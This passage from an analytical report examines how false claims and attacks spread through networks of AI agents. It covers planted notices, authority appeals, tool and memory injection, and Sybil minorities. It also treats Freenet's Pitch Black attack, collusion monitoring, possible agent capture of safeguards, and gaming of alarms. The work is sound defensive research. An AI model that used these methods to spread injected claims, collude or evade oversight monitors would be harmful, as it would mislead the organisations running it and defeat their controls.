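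| Network | Reproduction number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 84.2% |
| Full mesh | 1.13 | 80.8% |
| Hub-heavy | 1.21 | 79.5% |

The ring did best, as the threshold formula would predict. The formula cannot explain why the hub-heavy network did worse than the full mesh, because removing links from a full mesh cannot help a message spread if *p* stays the same. Agents may have been more willing to believe a hub, and Jamshidi's model of how they adopt claims accounts for the sender's position. The difference may also mean little, since a network of six agents has little room for hubs.

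The reproduction number also rose from 0.89 with three agents to 1.31 with twelve, and from 0.78 after one round of discussion to 1.32 after ten. Ending conversations sooner might therefore help as much as removing links. Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile, such as an average "cascade size" of 7.6 in what appears to be a six-agent system. The direction of these results is therefore more reliable than the exact numbers.

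Private information also seems to spread less when agents have fewer links. In *Topology Matters* (2025), one agent held private data and the group then communicated for up to ten rounds. Dense networks leaked more of the data than sparse or hierarchical ones, whichever model the agents ran on.

### Where a message starts and how convincing it is

Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on the notice. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on it, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

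Fewer links slowed the spread but did not stop it. In teams arranged as a chain, the error moved one agent at a time, while in a full mesh it reached nearly everyone within three messages. In the researchers' model of the chain, fitted to tests with five agents, each agent had a 92% chance per round of convincing the next. At that rate, an error would travel more than 11 links on average before it stopped, so a five-agent chain offers little protection.

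In two frameworks where a supervisor directs several workers, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. An error that began with the supervisor reached every agent in both. One that began with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because it could spread only if the supervisor accepted it, which means a hub can stop a message as well as spread it.

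An attacker can also raise *p*. In one framework, a bare false claim corrupted the final result in 11.7% of runs on rule-following tasks, but the same claim with a false appeal to authority did so in every run. A network sparse enough to keep honest mistakes from spreading widely may be far above the threshold for a message designed to spread.

Defenders can also lower *p*, and halving it contains a message as effectively as halving the number of further links. Xie and colleagues built a software layer that compares each claim with a record of confirmed ones before passing it on. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs without removing any links.

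A short contact list may not protect an agent whose contacts deal with the outside world. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), attacks on sensitive agents through honest intermediaries succeeded 40% to 78% of the time across three frameworks and five network shapes.

Slowing a message helps only if someone uses the extra time. Xie and colleagues found that a correction at the second step left one round of contaminated work to undo, while a correction at the sixth left nearly four. By then, cutting off the attacker is not enough, because the agents it has misled may keep spreading the message. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks that began with a corrupted tool succeeded 30% more often when the defence dealt only with the original attackers than when it also corrected the agents they had misled. A manufacturer that revokes its link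 to a compromised supplier would therefore also need to find out which of its own agents the supplier had misled.

### Sparse networks and stubborn minorities

The threshold describes a single message that spreads from one source. An attacker with many Sybil identities could instead have them all repeat the same message until the other agents adopt it. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, using a game in which pairs of agents try to choose the same word from two options. They simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents, each remembering its last five rounds. The agents' choices came from tables of response probabilities taken from four language models, rather than from live models.

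Once the agents had settled on a word, the researchers replaced some of them with committed agents that always used the other word. They looked for the smallest number of committed agents that would convert the rest in at least half of the runs. In a hub-heavy network of 10,000 agents, the median of this minimum was about 260 when the committed agents replaced the hubs, 1,600 when they replaced agents at random and 3,490 when they replaced the agents with the fewest links.

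By those figures, an attacker needs far fewer hubs than other agents, but almost the same number of links. The 260 hubs have roughly 14,000 links in all, and so do the 1,600 random agents and the 3,490 poorly connected ones. This is a rough calculation from medians across many word pairs, but it suggests that the attacker's share of all links matters more than the number of identities. An attacker who has to win every link separately would gain little by concentrating them on a few fake identities. One who steals the keys of existing hubs gets their links without having to win them, so hubs' keys need the best protection.

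Attackers often needed a smaller share of a sparse network than of a dense one to overturn the word the agents preferred. With response patterns from the model Phi-4, randomly placed attackers had to make up 28.8% of a full mesh, but only 12.8% of a network in which every agent had four links. For GPT-4o the figures were 16.6% and 12.2%. For Llama 3.1 the sparse network required the larger share, 30.7% compared with 23.7% for the full mesh.

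This is probably because an agent with four contacts hears from the same four repeatedly. If two of them are attackers, half of what it hears comes from attackers, even if attackers are rare in the network. A short contact list may therefore protect an agent from a stranger's single message but make it more dependent on each contact. The game is about conventions, so its results probably apply better to conventions such as customary prices than to harmful commands.

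### What fewer links cost

The links that carry errors also carry corrections and good ideas. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured both effects with six GPT-3.5 agents answering multiple-choice questions. They took 500 questions the team had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the team's final answer changed. They then took 500 questions the team had got wrong and gave one agent the right answer.

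Shen and colleagues' measure of how far an error spreads was up to 19% lower in a chain than in a full mesh. But the full mesh raised the same measure for correct answers by 10.5%, and teams with a moderate number of links answered most accurately. They recommend giving accurate agents many links and error-prone agents few, which requires knowing in advance which agents are accurate. Their experiments used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, and current models may be better at telling a good correction from a bad one.

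Niu and colleagues calculated when a suitable middle range exists. In their example, 32 agents each have a 65% chance of being right, and each takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. To be right 90% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours. The number of links that keeps errors below the threshold depends on how readily agents accept false claims:

- If agents accept one claim in six, even a full mesh is safe.
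- If they accept one in three, each agent can have up to 24 links, so anything from 16 to 24 meets both requirements.
- If they accept two in three, 16 links are already too many, and no network is both accurate and safe.

The calculation assumes that agents make mistakes independently. Agents that run on the same model often make the same mistakes, so asking more neighbours would help less than the calculation suggests.

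Fewer links can also delay agreement. In one of Passaro and colleagues' cases, agents with four links each took twelve times as long to agree on a word as agents in a full mesh. With 16 links each, agents took at most 1.8 times as long for all eleven word pairs tested on that model. In a network of 10,000 agents, 16 links each is still very sparse, so agents may not need many more contacts to recover most of the speed.

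Another option is to limit forwarding instead of contacts. Niu and colleagues proved that if each sender must divide a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, the threshold no longer depends on how many contacts it has. Suppose an agent may repeat a claim to only two others, and each accepts it with probability one third. Each agent that repeats the claim then passes it on to an average of 0.67 new agents, so the claim fades whether agents have five contacts or 50. A purchasing agent could keep a long list of suppliers under such a rule. Software outside the agent would have to enforce the rule and recognise the claim even after the agent had rephrased it.

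### Larger networks, several owners and changing contacts

Most of these experiments used about six agents. The threshold applies to large networks, where a message can die out long before it reaches everyone, and a six-agent test cannot show this. Passaro and colleagues did simulate large networks, but their agents only chose between two words.

The threshold formula also assumes that agents accept or reject a message independently, which may be wrong when they all run on the same model. Suppose agents with three links each accept 40% of false claims. The formula gives 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, so the claims should die out. But if the agents all accept the same 40% because they share a model, those claims will reach the whole network. Using several models would reduce this risk.

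In each experiment, one research team also controlled all the agents. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often one company's agent accepts a false claim from another's. The rate could be lower than in these tests if companies tell their agents to distrust outsiders, or higher if an outside agent appears to have authority.

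The experiments mostly kept each network's links fixed, while real contact lists change. When Passaro and colleagues gave agents new partners before every interaction, the agents typically agreed 14% sooner, and 45% sooner in the ten slowest cases. Agents that often change contacts may therefore lose some of the delay a sparse network provides. Automatically approving new contacts could make this worse, because a misled agent might gain more of them while the message is still spreading.

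### Shared tools and data stores

Shared tools and data stores also act as links, even between agents not on each other's contact lists. If 20 agents can all read and edit the same file, each can affect the other 19, much as in a full mesh. The threshold among them would be about 0.06, even if each agent had only three approved contacts. Any agent misled by a false claim in the file could then pass that claim to its own contacts.

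The message board that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents used is an extreme example. Passaro and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

Zhou and colleagues tested harm that enters through an agent's tools or memory and then spreads by message, but they did not test a shared store. With agents running on GPT-4o-mini and no defence, 67.5% of attacks through tools and 38.3% of attacks through memory succeeded after three rounds. Attacks through misleading prompts succeeded 18% to 59% of the time, depending on the questions. With Qwen3, attacks through tools succeeded 14.3% of the time, so the danger varies greatly between models.

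A data store can also keep a false claim in circulation after the attacker has gone. Revoking a trust link stops new messages, but a false entry in a shared supplier database will keep misleading the agents that read it until someone corrects it. An organisation could restrict access to the agents that need to read or edit the store. If the store also recorded which agents wrote and read each entry, staff could remove everything a compromised agent had added and identify the agents that had read it.

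## What hiding the graph protects and what it conceals

Staff can trace a false claim through a shared data store only if the store records who used it and they are allowed to read that record. An organisation must likewise decide who may see the links between agents. An allowlist blocks strangers whether or not outsiders can see whom an agent talks to, so the organisation can decide separately whether to hide the graph. Hiding it protects people and companies, but it also stops anyone from checking what other nodes report and from noticing harm that spans many links. On Freenet's darknet, unchecked reports let a few dishonest nodes destroy other people's documents, and the developers took 14 years to release a fix.

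### What concealment protects, and from whom

Freenet's darknet hides its users because some of them could be punished just for taking part. Few of the people AI agents act for face that danger, though a journalist might if their agent exchanges messages with a source's agent.

Hiding the graph also makes it harder to choose targets. An attacker who takes over hubs needs far fewer agents than one who chooses at random, but can't tell which agents are hubs without seeing the graph.

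A company may care most about hiding its structure and plans. Suppose a carmaker's purchasing agent gains a link to a battery maker's sales agent in March, and the companies announce a deal in June. A competitor who could see the graph would have three months' warning without reading any messages. Links inside a company are revealing too. If a fraudster can see that the agent that reads customers' emails has a link to the agent that issues refunds, they know where to send a false complaint.

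Hiding the graph conceals links from strangers and competitors, but not from a contact, who already knows about the link, or from whoever runs a registry that records it. Encryption doesn't fully hide links from someone watching the traffic. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* suggests that researchers could infer how agents interact from the size and timing of their packets, and an attacker could presumably do the same.

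### How Freenet nodes swap locations

Freenet passes each request to the contact whose location is closest to the document's key, a method called greedy routing. Locations and keys lie on a circle where 0 and 1 are the same point, so 0.1 and 0.9 are only 0.2 apart.

Each new node starts at a random location, so nodes swap locations to bring contacts closer together on the circle. Evans, GauthierDickey and Grothoff (2007), in *Routing in the Dark*, describe how two nodes decide whether to swap:

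1. Each node tells the other the locations of its contacts.
2. They calculate the distance from each node to each of its own contacts and multiply all the distances together.
3. They calculate what the product would be if they exchanged locations.
4. If the new product is no larger than the old one, they swap. If it is larger, they swap with a probability equal to the old product divided by the new one.

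Occasionally accepting a swap that makes things worse keeps the network from getting stuck in a poor arrangement that no single swap can improve.

In the paper's example, a node at 0.60 has contacts at 0.10 and 0.85, and a node at 0.90 has contacts at 0.25 and 0.30. The product of the four distances is 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.60, or 0.04875. If the nodes swapped positions, the product would fall to 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.35 × 0.30, or 0.0042, so they swap. If they later considered swapping back, the probability of doing so would be 0.0042 ÷ 0.04875, or about 9%. The example measures distances along a straight line. Around the circle, the products would be 0.0175 before the swap and 0.00105 after it, so the nodes would still swap.

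The swap changes the order in which nodes try their contacts, but not the contacts themselves. Suppose the node now at 0.90 requests a document with the key 0.23. It first sends the request to its contact at 0.10, which has neither the document nor another contact to forward the request to. It then tries the node now at 0.60, which forwards the request to its contact at 0.25, where the document is.

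### The Pitch Black attack

Each node in a swap must rely on what the other reports about its contacts. Evans and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this after persuading just one honest user to approve a link.

Suppose the attacker picks the location 0.50 and targets a victim at 0.20, whose contacts are close by at 0.15 and 0.30. The attacker's node claims to have three contacts, all at 0.201. Under the swapping rule, trading locations would reduce the product of the two nodes' distances to their contacts from about 0.00013 to 0.00000000007, so the victim accepts the swap and moves to 0.50, far from its real contacts.

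The attacker should now be at 0.20 but goes back to 0.50 and proposes a swap to another node. That leaves two nodes at 0.50 and none at 0.20. The victim keeps swapping honestly and may pass 0.50 to another node. As the attacker repeats this, more nodes cluster around the same few locations.

The documents' keys are still spread evenly around the circle, so the crowded nodes have little to store. The few nodes left elsewhere each have to cover a long stretch of the circle, so they run out of space and discard documents.

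The victim cannot expose the lie because that would require checking with the attacker's supposed contacts, and the victim can communicate only with its own. The attacker's real contacts may notice that its location keeps returning to 0.50, but they cannot rule out that it got that location in a swap with another member of the network.

To measure the damage, Evans and colleagues ran Freenet's own software, with minor changes, on a test network of 800 nodes. They filled a quarter of the storage with documents and let the nodes swap normally for about two hours. They then turned two, four or eight random nodes into attackers, each with no more resources than an ordinary user. About three hours later, the network had lost between 15% and 60% of its documents on average, depending on the number of attackers. A real network would probably have lost less, because Freenet also makes copies along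 the route, while the test kept each document only on the node closest to its key.

This attack worked with two dishonest nodes, and even eight were only 1% of the network. Graph defences against fake identities would have been little help. SybilLimit, for example, accepts about ten fakes per attack link, which is more than this attack needed.

Newcomers could cause similar crowding by accident. Suppose the long-standing nodes' locations are already concentrated in one part of the circle. A newcomer whose random location is in that part may swap locations with a long-standing node that is further out. If the newcomer then leaves for good, the outlying location is lost. Freenet's users had reported such crowding before anyone could explain it.

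Evans and colleagues considered several defences and found none satisfactory. Nodes could periodically return to random locations, but this would undo useful swaps as well as harmful ones. A node could look for locations that were suspiciously close together, but it would need to know the size of the network, which is hard to estimate when nobody can see all of it. Freenet's developers suggested making a node prove how many contacts it had, using a calculation that only those contacts could do, but an attacker with enough computing power could do the calculation for invented contacts. Letting the victim question the contacts directly would work, but it would reveal the graph.

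### The repair

The eventual solution was for nodes to look for empty parts of the circle and move into them, which avoided the need to work out who was lying. Oskar Sandberg, one of the designers of the swapping method, proposed this in 2008, but nobody showed in a simulation that it worked until 2016. *Mitigate the Pitch Black attack (the simulation works)*, by the Freenet developer Arne Babenhauserheide under the pseudonym ArneBab, describes the result.

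Before each swap, a node picks a random location, sends a request towards it, and measures the gap between that location and the closest node the request reached. If the gap exceeds the node's average distance to its contacts by more than 0.037, the node moves to the random location. For example, a request for 0.70 might get no closer than 0.62, a gap of 0.08. If the node's contacts are 0.02 away on average, the difference is 0.06 and the node moves to 0.70. In a random network where everyone has six contacts, about 95% of searches end within 0.037 of their target, so a larger gap is suspicious.

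In the simulation, a few attackers could no longer empty parts of the circle. They could still keep the nodes from reaching the most efficient arrangement, though ArneBab expected routing to remain good enough.

The developers later found that attackers might defeat the distance test by using many slightly different locations. They planned a more direct test. A node would store random data on the network and try to retrieve it after a delay. If the data was gone, the node would take over the location where it should have been. An attacker couldn't easily treat the test data differently, because nobody else would know who stored it.

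NLnet's *Fix the Pitch Black Attack in Freenet routing* records an October 2019 grant for the work, with money from the European Commission. Build 1490 was the first release with a defence, and Hyphanet's *Freenet build 1490 released* warned that it needed more tests. It did cause trouble. According to Hyphanet's *Freenet build 1491 released*, opennet nodes, which should never swap, had begun swapping when their connections failed. This disturbed the network's structure and document storage until build 1491 stopped it.

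The developers considered the defence finished with build 1492. A copy of Freenet's news page saved by OONI (2021), a project that monitors internet censorship, dates the release to 4 November 2021. Hyphanet's *Freenet build 1492 released* reports a test in which the defence reduced the attack's impact and the network recovered. The repair reached users, but the evidence that it works comes from its developers, who describe the attack as mitigated rather than impossible.

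### Which agent systems share the weakness

Agents that connect directly to their contacts, as on Pilot Protocol, do not need locations or swaps, so the Pitch Black attack cannot harm them. But the same weakness can appear wherever an agent acts on what another agent tells it about links it cannot see.

Hiding the graph probably makes referrals hard to verify. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent accepts a new supplier if three other retailers already trust it. If the graph is hidden, the supplier can claim that they do without proof. The agent could ask for a signed statement from each retailer, but the signatures would prove only that three keys exist, and one party might hold them all. If the agent insists on names it can check, the supplier has to reveal part of its customer list.

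A registry that records every link could confirm the claim with a yes or no, without naming anyone. It would need to limit the questions, because a competitor that asked about 1,000 retailers one at a time could reconstruct the whole list.

Freenet's repair suggests that agents could measure what they need to know instead of asking about it. A purchasing agent could place a small trial order before a large one, whatever the supplier says about its other customers. The trial would let the agent observe quality and delivery times for itself, but it would not show whether the supplier is secretly fixing prices with its competitors.

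### Harm that only the whole graph shows

Some harmful arrangements look normal to anyone who sees only part of them. Suppose one party runs three agents and wants them to look successful. Agent A sells data to B, B sells a report to C, and C sells advice to A, all at inflated prices. A bank that sees only one agent's accounts finds a customer and a supplier. Someone who could see all three sales would notice that the money goes round in a circle. More generally, an organisation can see everything its own agents do and still miss the pattern they are part of, which Reid and colleagues call a "population-scale monitoring gap".

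A trust graph would not be enough to find this pattern, because it shows only who may communicate. Overseers would need an interaction graph, which records who actually communicates or trades, and how often. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* notes this limit in its own data, which do not show whether a trust link is busy or unused.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring the interaction graph of a whole market of agents, partly to catch circular trades and price-fixing among agents that claim to be independent. The monitoring is also meant to detect "patchwork AGI", a group of specialised agents that can together do any task people can, although none could alone. On a small scale, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trends and a fourth write the report. Testing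 each agent separately would not reveal what the group could do, so the paper proposes looking for groups whose members are in close and lasting contact, especially if the group is also gaining resources and solving new kinds of problem.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes software that keeps a graph of how often agents communicate, which tasks they delegate and which resources they share. The software searches for groups with unusually many links among their members and combines several warning signs in an index. One of these signs is a measure similar to the Herfindahl index, which economists calculate by squaring each firm's market share and adding the results. If five groups each had 20% of the computing power, this measure would be 0.20. If one had 60% and the other four had 10% each, it would be 0.40. If the combined index rose above a set level, the system would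 refer the group to a judicial body, and it could freeze the group's agents without stopping the rest of the market.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests using separate overseer agents with no stake in the market. They would monitor prices, bids and resource use, as well as messages, tool calls and what agents write to memory. Monitoring prices could catch sellers' agents that raise prices together even when no link in the graph connects them. An overseer that found a suspicious pattern could slow the agents down, make them act partly at random or call in a person.

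All of this depends on conditions that do not yet exist for most agents:

- **A place to watch from.** A marketplace can observe its own members, but Reid and colleagues point out that in open environments no platform sits between the agents. Organisations could pool partial records, but the methods for doing so are at an early stage.
- **Stable identities.** Tomašev and colleagues warn that operators can delete agents, restart them, copy them or have them act through others. If an operator replaced 20 colluding agents every day with copies under new names, software looking for long-lasting groups might never find one. Linking agents to verified principals would help.
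- **A way to recognise innocent groups.** A courier firm's 1,000 agents would also have many links to one another. Closeness alone is a reason to look further, not evidence of wrongdoing.
- **Alarms that agents cannot learn to avoid.** If the limit is 100 trades an hour, agents may settle at 99. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the criteria secret and change them, as auditors do, but this also makes it harder for an honest firm to challenge a mistaken freeze.

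### Three answers to who sees the graph

An organisation that designs a network of agents can choose among three basic arrangements. The table compares them, assuming that each works as intended.

| | Nobody sees the whole graph | A registry or auditor sees it | Everyone sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Freenet's darknet | A marketplace with private records | A public list of links |
| Who can pick out the hubs | Nobody | The overseer | Everyone |
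| Who can check a claim about someone's contacts | Only those contacts | The overseer | Everyone |
| Who can look for harmful patterns | Nobody | The overseer | Everyone |
| Main danger | Lies and collusion go unnoticed | Someone steals or misuses the records | Attackers and competitors use the list |

Complete secrecy makes sense for people who could go to prison if an overseer's records leaked, even though it weakens their protection against dishonest members. For most companies, however, fraud by a business partner is probably a greater danger than a government raid on the registry.

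Full publicity could suit public bodies, or services such as weather forecasts that have little to hide. It helps oversight less than it seems to, because a list of links between agents does not show who runs them. In the circular sales example, everyone could see the links between A, B and C, but only someone who knew their principals could tell that one party was on every side. Publishing the principals too would solve this but expose far more about the companies.

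For most commercial networks, an overseer with limited access seems the best choice, but it concentrates the risk. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture the central systems and switch off the safeguards or turn them against others. A designer could reduce this danger by dividing the records. For example, one organisation could hold the graph with a random code for each agent, while another holds the list that connects codes to principals. They would combine the two only for a specific investigation. Neither could misuse the combined records alone, though someone who recognised a few agents by their trading partners might identify the rest.

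### Pilot's exposed trust links

Pilot Protocol belongs in the table's middle column because its registry records every trust link but is supposed to keep agents private from one another. In Teodor's draft, the registry rejects requests to list the main network's agents and does not give strangers a private agent's internet address.

The developer's own study of the network nevertheless began with a complete list of trust links. The list came from a statistics endpoint, an address where the registry's software answers requests for data about the network. On 11 February 2026 the endpoint returned both ends of every link, along with each agent's status and its description of what it does. The study does not state whether outsiders could have made the same request, but it calls the data "inherently public within the network". The draft, dated 6 April, has privacy rules for internet addresses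 and lists of agents but not for statistics about trust links, so it does not show whether the endpoint still returns the links.

The published study shows what such a list gives away. It prints the addresses and descriptions of the ten best-connected agents. The second, with 29 links, describes its work as onboarding, setup and support. That makes it an obvious target for an attacker looking for an agent that many others listen to and that may be accustomed to helping newcomers.

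After the leak, a private agent would still refuse a stranger who had found it on the list, and the list did not show where its machine was. Pilot's limits on contact therefore still worked when its secrecy failed, which supports treating the two as separate protections. However, an attacker could use the list to choose which agents to ask for approval. Even without the list, an attacker could probably try each agent's number in turn, as fast as the registry's rate limits allowed, because the registry assigns numbers in order.

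The draft also creates more copies of the graph. Whenever a link changes, the main registry sends its complete records, including all trust pairs, to every backup registry. An audit log records when agents create and revoke links, and companies can export it to their own security systems. These features help investigators, who could look for an agent that gained 50 contacts in an hour. But a thief could also get the graph from a backup, or learn about revoked links from an exported log.

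Only the full list let people outside the company see signs, such as links between neighbouring addresses, that scripts had approved many of the links. The study suggests that future work consider differential privacy, which adds small random errors to published totals so that they reveal almost nothing about any one agent. That would protect the hubs, but it would also hide the links between neighbouring addresses. To avoid publishing a list of targets, Pilot could instead publish only totals and give the full list to an independent auditor, who could check the claim that agents chose their contacts freely.
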